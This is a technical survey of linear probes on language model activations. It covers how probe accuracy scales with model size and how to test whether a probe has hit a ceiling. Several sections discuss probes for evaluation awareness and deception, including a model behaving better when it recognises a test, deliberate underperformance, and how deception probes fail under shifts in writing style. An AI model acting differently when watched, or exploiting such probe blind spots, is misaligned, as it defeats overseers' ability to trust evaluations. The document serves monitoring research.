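In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for facts about how words are spelled. Larger models did not improve every probe, which suggests that width by itself does not make concepts easier to read.

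They read each model in two places. The first was the word itself, in a sentence with no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." The second was the end of a prompt to give the word's last letter, just before the model answered. To exclude shortcuts, they measured how far accuracy exceeded the best score of simple predictors that used only features such as the word's length.

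At the word itself, the last letter was readable in every model, and about 70% of that signal was already present in the token embedding, before any layer had processed it. This signal did not grow reliably with model size (correlation 0.47, p = 0.066). The correlations for the first letter and the most frequent letter were slightly negative. At the answer position, the correlation with size was 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter.

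Both readings come from the same models, with the same widths and the same words, so larger models aren't better at everything a probe might measure. The extra signal that appeared when the prompt included a question grew with model size, but only in later layers. In the first quarter of the network, the question had the same effect in small and large models. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute the answer, gather it from several tokens or only put it into a form that a linear probe can read.

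Deeper models have more layers, so picking the layer with the best test score gives them more chances to do well by luck. To avoid this common bias, Acharya and colleagues tried 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and chose between them on separate data. Choosing by test score would have added at most 0.019 to the accuracy on any task, and this gain did not grow with depth.

### The disputed power law for evaluation awareness

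A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that probes for this distinction improve with model size as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models and found no such power law.

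| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 98% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 38% |
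| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 43% |

With 200 test items per class, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The decline in Gemma 2 and the dip at Qwen 7B are probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Qwen 14B and 32B could be.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the only model family they share, Qwen 2.5, departed from the trend in both. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their main analysis, citing reports that Qwen's training data included test questions. Manek checked for memorisation of this particular test in two ways and found no sign of it. The 2025 study provides only weak evidence for a law that is supposed to hold within families, because the other families it lists have at most two sizes each, except Gemma 3, whose largest model also departed from the trend.

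Both studies computed the weights of the mean-difference readout from 203 short synthetic prompts or prompt pairs, then tested the readout on a different dataset. A low score could therefore mean that these weights transfer poorly, even if other weights would separate the test items well.

Chaudhary and colleagues also measured the distance of AUROC from 0.5. This measure counts a consistently backwards probe as a success, so an AUROC of 0.205 scores the same as 0.795. The LessWrong post *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports backwards probes like this. They were trained on role-playing and tested on deliberate underperformance, and had AUROCs of 0.205 on Llama 3.2 1B and 0.221 on the 3B version.

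Manek suggests that larger models represent the test context more abstractly, so that it becomes readable in earlier layers. Cho and colleagues saw a milder shift in the same direction, from the final layer in the GPT-2 models to 46–75% of the depth in larger ones. But Manek's best score for Qwen 14B came at 2% of the depth, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek's probes read activations before each layer's attention step, in which tokens exchange information. At the first layer, each activation therefore depends on a single token, and a probe can pick up a prompt's vocabulary but not its overall meaning. The score may reflect differences in wording rather than recognition of a test.

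### An apparent decline with size

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced a similar decline to the probe's training data. He trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Larger models appeared harder to probe when they wrote in other styles, such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's. According to a summary of Kumar's results, the average AUROC on these styles fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

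Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on styles left out of training. AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The models hadn't changed, so the decline came from the probes' weights. A probe trained on one style doesn't learn to cancel variation in style, because its estimate of Σ contains none. The recovery implies that little of this variation lies along the concept direction.

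Whether the decline in Gemma 2 has the same explanation is unknown, but Manek's probes also learned from a narrow set of prompts.

Kumar also reports that one direction is not enough to detect deception, but the result shows only that the leading principal component is a poor choice. With that component alone (k = 1), AUROC was 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more components recovered most of the signal. Principal components are not necessarily the best directions for detecting deception. The full probe that reached 0.998 also uses only one direction, as any two-class linear probe does, so a single well-chosen direction was enough on each dataset. The better evidence against a universal deception direction is that probes trained on one kind of deception failed on others, even after Kumar allowed for differences in the best layer.

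### Why another layer can help

Nordby and colleagues gained more from combining layers than from using larger models. Ensembles of probes on several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on the Harm-Pressure Knowledge test. For the second test, Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Knowledge (test)* (2026) lists an AUROC of 0.51 for layer 28 alone, 0.87 for three layers and 0.91 for five.

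More neurons from the same layer can't remove noise that they all share along the concept direction, but another layer may have different noise. Suppose two layers have each reached a ceiling at a d′² of 4, and the noise in their two readouts has a correlation of r. The best combination of the two then has a d′² of

8/(1 + r).

If the noise is identical, d′² stays at 4 and accuracy stays at 84%. If r is 0.5, d′² rises to 5.3, which would increase accuracy to 88%. If the noise is independent, d′² rises to 8, which would increase accuracy to 92%.

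Adding a layer can help a probe even when the concept can't be read from that layer alone. If a sentence's topic interferes with the concept in a late layer, and an earlier layer represents only the topic, a probe on both layers can use the earlier one to subtract the interference. The unresponsive neuron in the two-neuron example helped in the same way.

A linear readout of earlier and later layers together can use more features than a readout of either alone. Later layers compute functions that no weighted sum of earlier activations can reproduce, and earlier layers keep details that later ones discard. But combining layers can't remove the limit set by wrong or ambiguous labels.

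Nordby and colleagues attribute the ensemble's benefit to the gradual rotation of the deception direction from layer to layer. Rotation explains why weights fitted at one layer fail at another. But refitting the probe at each layer compensates for the rotation, so rotation alone would not give an ensemble an advantage over the best single layer.

The 78% gain may also overstate the value of combining layers, because it is measured against layer 28, and another layer might have done much better. On a related test, Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Choice (test)* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.949 for layer 28, higher than the five-layer ensemble's 0.909. Adding layers could not lower d′² if the weights were exact, so the ensemble's weights were probably imperfect for this test.

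This test's labels are doubtful too. When Cooney and colleagues checked answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an automated reviewer disputed 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of about 0.77. If the labels used for the 0.949 result are equally unreliable, the probe must be detecting something other than lies, such as the harmful framing of the questions.

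The benefit of using other layers is better established in vision models. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) used a small attention mechanism to combine all layers, which raised accuracy over a standard linear probe by an average of 5.54 percentage points on 20 datasets. The improvement was consistent across small, medium and large models, and largest for images unlike the training data. The mechanism weights the layers differently for each image, so it isn't a linear readout. A plain linear probe on many layers at once was unstable.

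*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) measured how much a probe gains from the best choice of layer and component in four families of vision models. The gain did not differ significantly between model sizes, but the test had little power because each family has few sizes. The results therefore give no clear evidence that other layers are less useful in larger models.

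### Rising and flat curves can both mislead

These trends don't show whether d′² has a ceiling in any individual model. The table shows two invented families of models. In the first, each neuron would add 0.04 to d′² without shared noise, but shared noise caps d′² at 2, 4 and 8 in successively wider models, which are also better at recognising the concept. In the second, no model has a ceiling, but each neuron adds less in the wider models.

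| Width | Ceiling in every model: whole layer | Half the neurons | No ceiling in any model: whole layer | Half the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 4 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 3.81 | 3.64 | 4 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 7.62 | 7.27 | 4 | 2 |

In the first family, d′² doubles when width doubles, as it would if the neurons were independent, yet half the neurons in any layer give almost the same d′² as the whole layer. In the second family, d′² stays flat as width grows, but every neuron in a layer contributes to it. Distinguishing these cases requires measurements within a model.

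A wider model also doesn't just sample more fully the same concept direction as a smaller, separately trained model. Cho and colleagues applied a probe from GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe fitted to GPT-2 Medium under the same protocol. A probe transferred from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 did no better than chance.

The number of labels is another confound. Wu and Wei fit a law in which the number of labels is multiplied by the square root of model size, so making a model four times as large has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. With a fixed set of labels, the advantage of larger models may come partly from their probes being easier to learn.

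### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of width, researchers would have to train models that differ only in width. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) comes close to this design, though it doesn't test concept probes. It trained 12-layer language models with widths of 576, 768 and 1,152, and models of width 768 with 9, 12 and 18 layers, all on the same text with the same number of tokens and the same optimisation. In this experiment, widening the 12-layer model of width 768 added more redundancy than deepening it. A measure of how well parts of the network can replace each other rose by 0.040 with extra width, but by only 0.003 with extra depth.

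A version of this experiment can be run without training new models. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) compares existing Pythia models of equal depth, including two with 32 layers and widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Concept probes could be fitted to this pair, though some other dimensions of the architecture also grow with width, so the comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of width.

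Researchers should probe every model with the same labelled examples and use separate data to choose the layer. They need enough examples for the widest layer. With 4,096 dimensions, the bias correction requires at least 2,051 per class. If they reduce the dimensions instead, they should choose how many to keep separately for each model. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) found in Pythia models that the best number of principal components falls when the labels are noisier, so one fixed number could favour some models over others.

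Skill is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because a wider model trained on the same text usually predicts it better. One could therefore compare the models twice, once after the same amount of training and once at the same prediction loss, using an earlier checkpoint of the wider model for the second comparison. If the wider model's advantage disappeared at equal loss, better learning would be a more likely explanation than the extra dimensions. If it remained, the extra dimensions would be more likely, although the earlier checkpoint would also have seen less text.

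## Testing whether a probe has reached a ceiling

Researchers can test for a ceiling by measuring d′² for increasing numbers of neurons from a single layer and working out whether d′² would keep rising if more were added. Neuroscientists developed most of the method. An asterisk marks each step that comes from their work or the theory behind it and that no published study appears to have validated on language models.

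1. Fix the concept, the labelled examples and the layer.
2. Draw many random subsets of the layer's neurons at each of several sizes, and repeat with random projections.
3. Estimate d′² for every subset with the bias correction.*
4. Fit a linear, a power-law and a saturating curve to the gains from adding neurons.*
5. Plot 1/d′² against 1/N and read off the intercept.*
6. Repeat the analysis on shuffled data, on data with extra noise along δ, and on synthetic data without a ceiling.*
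7. Check how the noise spectrum grows with N and how it lines up with δ.*
8. If d′² levels off, change one part of the experiment at a time to find the cause.

### Choosing the data and the subsets

A probe's ceiling depends on the labelled examples as well as the layer, so a curve that has flattened on one dataset may still be rising on another. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, researchers trained a small neural network to recognise correct answers to trivia questions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. When they retrained it on 64 leading directions instead of all 2,304 dimensions, it kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on similar questions but only 56% on questions about more obscure subjects.

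Picking the best layer after seeing the scores can make noise look like a weak signal, so one should choose the layer on separate examples, as Acharya and colleagues did. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, which leaves nothing to learn. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to chance, but the best layers averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the text, and one reached 0.62.

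Accuracy is often already at its maximum, so it can't be used to test whether a probe has stopped improving. The probes in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) had a median accuracy of 0.998 or 0.999 at every reported stage of a language model's training. Over the same stages, their margin, a continuous score, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

Doubling the subset size at each step helps, for example from 250 neurons to 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Kafashan and colleagues added neurons in 10,000 random orders. Repeated draws average out the variation from the choice of neurons, but not from the choice of examples, because every draw uses the same ones.

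Treating repeated cross-validation runs as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran cross-validation five times on data that contained no signal. When they treated the five runs as independent, a test that should have had a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 22% to 37%.

Large subsets of a network layer overlap heavily, a problem that brain recordings mostly avoid. Kafashan and colleagues assumed that their few hundred neurons were a tiny sample of a much larger population, but in a network one can read the whole layer. At full width every subset is the same, so the spread between subsets falls to zero even if the estimate is poor. Stopping at about half the layer's width reduces this problem but also shortens the curve.

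Random projections are a second way to shrink a layer, replacing individual neurons with a smaller number of random weighted sums of all of them. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 1,000 carries the whole concept, with a d′² of 4, and the others add only independent noise of the same variance. A random subset of 100 neurons then has a d′² of 4 if it contains that neuron and 0 if it doesn't. A random projection to 100 dimensions nearly always gives a value between 0.3 and 0.5. The average is 0.4 in both cases, so a much wider spread across subsets than across projections suggests that a few neurons carry most of the information.

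### Fitting the gains

The bias correction needs more examples per class than half the number of neurons, preferably several times more. Hai and Li used a different correction, which they call cross-fitting, on language models. They estimated δ separately on two halves of the data and put one estimate on each side of Σ⁻¹, so that neither estimate's error was multiplied by itself. In a simulation with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no difference between the classes, the plug-in estimate of d′ was 3.24 and the cross-fitted estimate was 0.50. Their method also shrinks the covariance, so it is not exactly unbiased.

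Suppose the corrected estimates of d′² are 2.86, 3.33, 3.64 and 3.81 at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 neurons. These estimates share data, so their errors are correlated. We can instead fit the curves to the gains between sizes, as Kafashan and colleagues did. The errors in successive gains are uncorrelated because a new neuron adds information only through the part of its response that the existing neurons can't predict.

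With 4,000 examples per class and Gaussian noise, the variance formula of Kanitscheider and colleagues gives a standard deviation of the estimate of 0.11 at 1,000 neurons and 0.13 at 2,000. If the errors at the two sizes were independent, the gain of 0.17 between them would also have a standard deviation of 0.17 and would be hard to distinguish from zero. Because successive gains have uncorrelated errors, the standard deviation of this gain is only about 0.06.

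The three curves make different predictions about the average gain per neuron:

- On a linear curve, d′² = cN, and the gain stays at c.
- On a power-law curve, d′² = aNᵖ, and the gain is proportional to Nᵖ⁻¹.
- On a saturating curve, the gain is c/(1 + cN/I∞)².

The four estimates above fit a saturating curve with c = 0.04 and I∞ = 4. On this curve, the gain per neuron falls 3.6-fold between 1,000 and 2,000 neurons. If d′² grew as √N, the gain would fall only 1.4-fold.

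Kafashan and colleagues also tried a variant whose early growth speeds up, but none of their curves can describe information that grows ever more slowly without stopping. This is why the power law has to be among the candidates. One can also combine it with the saturating curve, as

1/d′² = 1/(aNᵖ) + 1/I∞.

If this curve fits about as well with 1/I∞ set to zero, the data don't establish that there is a ceiling, though they may still give a lower limit for any ceiling that exists.

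### The reciprocal plot and how it fails

On a saturating curve, 1/d′² plotted against 1/N is a straight line with intercept 1/I∞. The table gives the four estimates and, for comparison, a population with d′² = 0.13√N, which has no ceiling.

| Neurons | Ceiling of 4: d′² | 1/d′² | No ceiling: d′² | 1/d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.86 | 0.350 | 2.06 | 0.487 |
| 500 | 3.33 | 0.300 | 2.91 | 0.344 |
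| 1,000 | 3.64 | 0.275 | 4.11 | 0.243 |
| 2,000 | 3.81 | 0.262 | 5.81 | 0.172 |

In the population with a ceiling, 1/d′² falls by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 as 1/N halves three times. Extending the line to 1/N = 0 lowers 1/d′² by another 0.0125, to 0.25, so d′² has a ceiling of 4.

In the other population, a line through the last two points has an intercept of about 0.10, which would put the ceiling at about 10 and predict a d′² of 8.7 at 10,000 neurons. The true value there is 13. A line fitted to all four points has an R² of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.148, which suggests a ceiling of 6.8. The 2,000 neurons would then seem to be 86% of the way to the ceiling, although this population has none. A positive intercept therefore doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, even if it is statistically significant. This is one reason neuroscientists still disagree about how far to extrapolate recordings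 from the visual cortex.

Drawing a separate line through each pair of neighbouring points is more informative. All three intercepts are 0.25 in the population with a ceiling, but they are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10 in the one without, so its estimated ceiling rises from 5 to 7 to 10 as the subsets grow. A falling intercept means the saturating formula is wrong for this layer. The layer could still have a higher ceiling, because the combined curve above also gives intercepts that fall towards 1/I∞.

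Another check is to leave out the largest size and predict its d′² from the smaller sizes. For the population without a ceiling, a line through the values at 500 and 1,000 neurons predicts a d′² of 5.2 at 2,000 neurons, but the true value is 5.8. With enough examples, one would notice this difference.

### Controls

The shuffled control needs its own bias correction, after which its d′² should grow linearly with the number of neurons. In the example with a ceiling of 4, assuming the noise described earlier, d′² should reach 79 at 2,000 neurons after shuffling, compared with 3.81 in the original data. If the shuffled curve also flattened, the analysis would be at fault.

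The shuffle control is weaker in a network than in a brain. Suppose 2,000 neurons all mix the same 100 variables. The real d′² stops growing at 100 neurons because further neurons add no new information, but the shuffled d′² keeps growing because shuffling turns each neuron's variation into private noise. Information-limiting noise produces the same pattern. The noise spectrum would distinguish the two cases, since the variance would drop to zero after the 100th component if the neurons were only mixing 100 variables.

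Adding noise of known size along δ tests whether the analysis can detect a ceiling. The test draws a random number z with variance ε for each example and adds zδ to that example's activations. This raises 1/d′² by ε for any number of neurons, according to the formula derived earlier. With ε = 0.25, the intercept in the worked example should double to 0.50 and the ceiling should halve to 2.

In practice the shift will be somewhat smaller, because the researcher has only an estimate of δ. The added noise therefore lies along a slightly wrong direction, and the readout can partly cancel it. If the estimate came from 4,000 separate examples per class, 1/d′² would rise by about 0.24 at 250 neurons and about 0.20 at 2,000. A simulation can estimate the shift to expect for a given dataset.

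An intercept shift of exactly the expected size would not show that the original intercept was correct. Adding the same noise to the √N population creates a real ceiling of 4, but the line through the last two points has an intercept of 0.35, which suggests a ceiling of 2.9. This estimate is too low because the intercept still includes the false 0.10 from before the noise was added.

Synthetic data without a ceiling can show how often the analysis finds a ceiling that isn't there. Moosavi and colleagues generated Gaussian activity with a chosen noise spectrum and then set how much of the signal lay along each noise component. To apply this to a probe, one would copy the layer's noise spectrum, choose an alignment that gives unlimited growth, and match the real data in the number of examples and in d′² at the smallest subset size. One would then run the whole analysis on, say, 100 such datasets.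 If it prefers the saturating curve in 30 of them, the same preference in the real data is weak evidence of a ceiling. The hardest and most useful test uses an alignment just on the unlimited side of the boundary between saturating and unlimited growth.

### Checking the noise spectrum

The noise spectrum provides a second test that doesn't rely on the shape of the d′² curve. For each subset size, one calculates the variance of each noise component and the share of δ along it, then fits the exponents α and γ introduced earlier. The fitted exponents imply a ceiling only if γ exceeds (2 + α)/(1 + α).

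The same exponents predict how fast d′² should grow, so each method can be used to check the other. For example, if α is 0.5 and γ is 1.33, the boundary is 1.67 and d′² should grow roughly as √N. If a saturating curve fit the gains in that layer better, at least one of the analyses would be wrong.

Both exponents need correction for the limited number of examples. Besides the simulations described earlier, Moosavi and colleagues used a simpler method for γ. They estimated it with more and more trials, plotted the estimates against one over the number of trials, and extended the line to zero, which corresponds to unlimited trials.

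Nobody seems to have tested whether the power laws hold for the variation among a language model's inputs. The boundary formula applies only if the measurements fall on straight lines when plotted on logarithmic axes. Researchers have run only simpler noise checks on these models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, for instance, compared the largest variance outside a concept's subspace with the variance that random noise alone would produce.

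### Finding the cause of a plateau

A plateau in a probe's score may not be a ceiling, and even a convincing ceiling doesn't show where the noise comes from. The table lists six changes that can distinguish between the possible causes.

| Change | Expected result | Cause it points to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples | The score on new examples rises, and the curve flattens at a larger number of neurons | Too few examples | Collect more labels |
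| Cleaner labels | d′² rises, most of all in large subsets | Wrong or inconsistent labels | Correct the test labels first, then the training labels |
| Nuisance features held fixed | The intercept of the reciprocal plot falls | Other features vary along δ | Measure those features separately and correct for them |
| Optimal readout in place of the mean difference | The plateau rises or disappears | The weights ignore shared noise | Use Σ⁻¹δ or logistic regression |
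| Nonlinear probe | It beats the linear probe on the same examples | The class averages miss some of the information | Use the nonlinear probe or try a later layer |
| Another layer | d′² is higher there, or in the two layers together | The noise or the missing information is specific to one layer | Switch layers or combine them |

Researchers have made some form of each of these changes on language models, though not to explain a measured ceiling. It makes sense to vary the number of examples first, because having too few distorts all the other comparisons.

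#### More examples

Linear probes may need far more examples than researchers usually have. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* first fitted the optimal readout for Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 examples, about 6.5 per dimension, and got a test AUROC of 0.557. With 1.22 million examples it reached 0.610, which closed 41% of the gap to a small neural network. At that size, shrinking the covariance changed AUROC by at most 0.01.

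One can also fit a curve to the score as the number of labels grows. The law that Wu and Wei fitted to their truth task implies that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, the error (1 − AUROC) is about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000, which is close to the floor for unlimited labels. A plateau needs an explanation other than too few labels only if it remains at that floor.

#### Cleaner labels

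Halving the rate of random label errors from 10% to 5% raises the limit on d′² from 7.1 to 17, so if label errors cause the ceiling, relabelling even part of the data should produce a visible change. If relabelling is too expensive, one can add errors instead. Raising the error rate to 20% should lower the limit to 2.25. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used this kind of experiment to compare probing methods, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. It also warns against choosing a method by its score on corrupted labels.

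Label errors matter more in the test set than in the training set. Randomly flipping labels shortens δ and adds noise along it, but doesn't change the direction of the optimal weights. A probe trained on many noisy labels can therefore be nearly as good as one trained on clean labels, and appear to have a ceiling only because some test labels are wrong.

Hai and Li studied a similar problem, in which many examples contain no evidence about the label. They probed six language models for social attributes such as gender and religion. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, with d′ between about 8 and 40. When only 30% of sentences mentioned it and the rest had random labels, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Their theory puts the maximum at about 0.755, however far apart the two classes are in the informative sentences.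 This corresponds to a separability limit of 1.7. Adding neurons would not raise this limit, and under their model a nonlinear probe wouldn't either.

#### Nuisance features

Holding a feature such as topic or writing style fixed raises d′² if the feature was adding noise along δ, and lowers it if the probe was using the feature as a shortcut. Such shortcuts may be common, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a high average cosine similarity (0.62) between their standard probes and probes trained without access to the concept.

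Hai and Li's results suggest that wording can have a large effect on d′. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, d′ was 8.3 when the sentences came from fixed templates and 2.8 when a language model had paraphrased them. So d′² fell almost ninefold, although AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984. Some of the drop may come from differences between the two samples.

Choosing examples that hold a nuisance feature fixed is safer than deleting the feature's direction from the activations. If that direction lies along δ, deleting it also deletes the concept. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, 78% to 91% of pairs of arithmetic concepts overlapped more than chance would predict, so such losses are likely.

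Holding the feature constant in an experiment can help diagnose a ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the feature will vary again when the probe is in use. A second probe might be able to measure the feature from another layer, and developers could then adjust the first probe's threshold based on the result. If the feature is visible in the prompt, as the language of a text is, developers can fit a separate threshold for each value.

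#### The readout

Changing the weights needs no new data. Hai and Li give formulas for a single nuisance feature whose direction has a correlation ρ with the concept direction, once both are in units of the remaining noise. Let s² be the separability without the nuisance feature and η² the feature's variance. The optimal readout reaches

s²[1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²)],

while a readout along the concept direction reaches s²/(1 + ρ²η²).

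Suppose 1,000 neurons give s² = 16, η² = 10 and ρ = 0.8. The optimal readout then has a d′² of 6.7, and the simpler one has a d′² of 2.2. If s² and η² grow in proportion to the number of neurons, then at 10,000 neurons the optimal readout has a d′² of 59, while the simpler one is at 2.46 and cannot exceed 2.5 however many neurons are added. If ρ is 1, the two formulas are identical and changing the weights doesn't help.

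In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, the mean-difference readout had an AUROC of 0.54 on validation data from Qwen2.5-3B, and the optimal readout had 0.70. On questions about obscure subjects, which neither readout had trained on, the mean difference did better, with 0.67 against 0.60. Weights that cancel the noise in one dataset may not cancel it in another, so the comparison should use data like those the probe will be used on.

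#### A nonlinear probe

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* points out that if the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no probe can have a higher AUROC than the optimal linear readout. A reliable gain from a nonlinear probe therefore means that the classes are not Gaussian with the same covariance. In the medical study, small neural networks beat linear probes by 0.037 AUROC on average, but the gain was statistically clear for only one combination of model and writing style.

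A nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one because of how the task was set up. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, neural networks beat the optimal linear readout by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on the trivia questions. The researchers had added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to detect whether that word matched the answer's correctness. Even if a model linearly represents both the answer's correctness and the added word, no weighted sum of the two can separate matches from mismatches. The paper acknowledges that the neural networks may have computed the match themselves.

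The absence of a gain is also inconclusive. Hai and Li simulated classes on a curved surface, where a linear readout has a ceiling because it measures the straight-line distance between the classes. With noise in every direction, neural networks and a method given the exact shape of the surface both recovered almost none of the difference.

#### Another layer

If another layer does better by itself, the remedy is to move the probe to that layer. Hai and Li tested every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base on the dataset in which only 30% of the sentences were informative. The last layer was never the best, and switching from it to the best layer raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The best layer was often one of the earliest, probably because the attributes depended on single words.

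If a probe trained on two layers together outperforms probes trained on either layer alone, combining the layers is worth the extra resources. The joint probe has more dimensions and so needs more examples. A fair comparison uses the same number of examples per dimension for the joint and single-layer probes.

If none of the six changes raises the plateau, the inputs may not contain enough information to determine the label. For example, a short message might be a joke or a threat, and no readout can distinguish the two without the rest of the conversation. In that case, the input needs to include more context.
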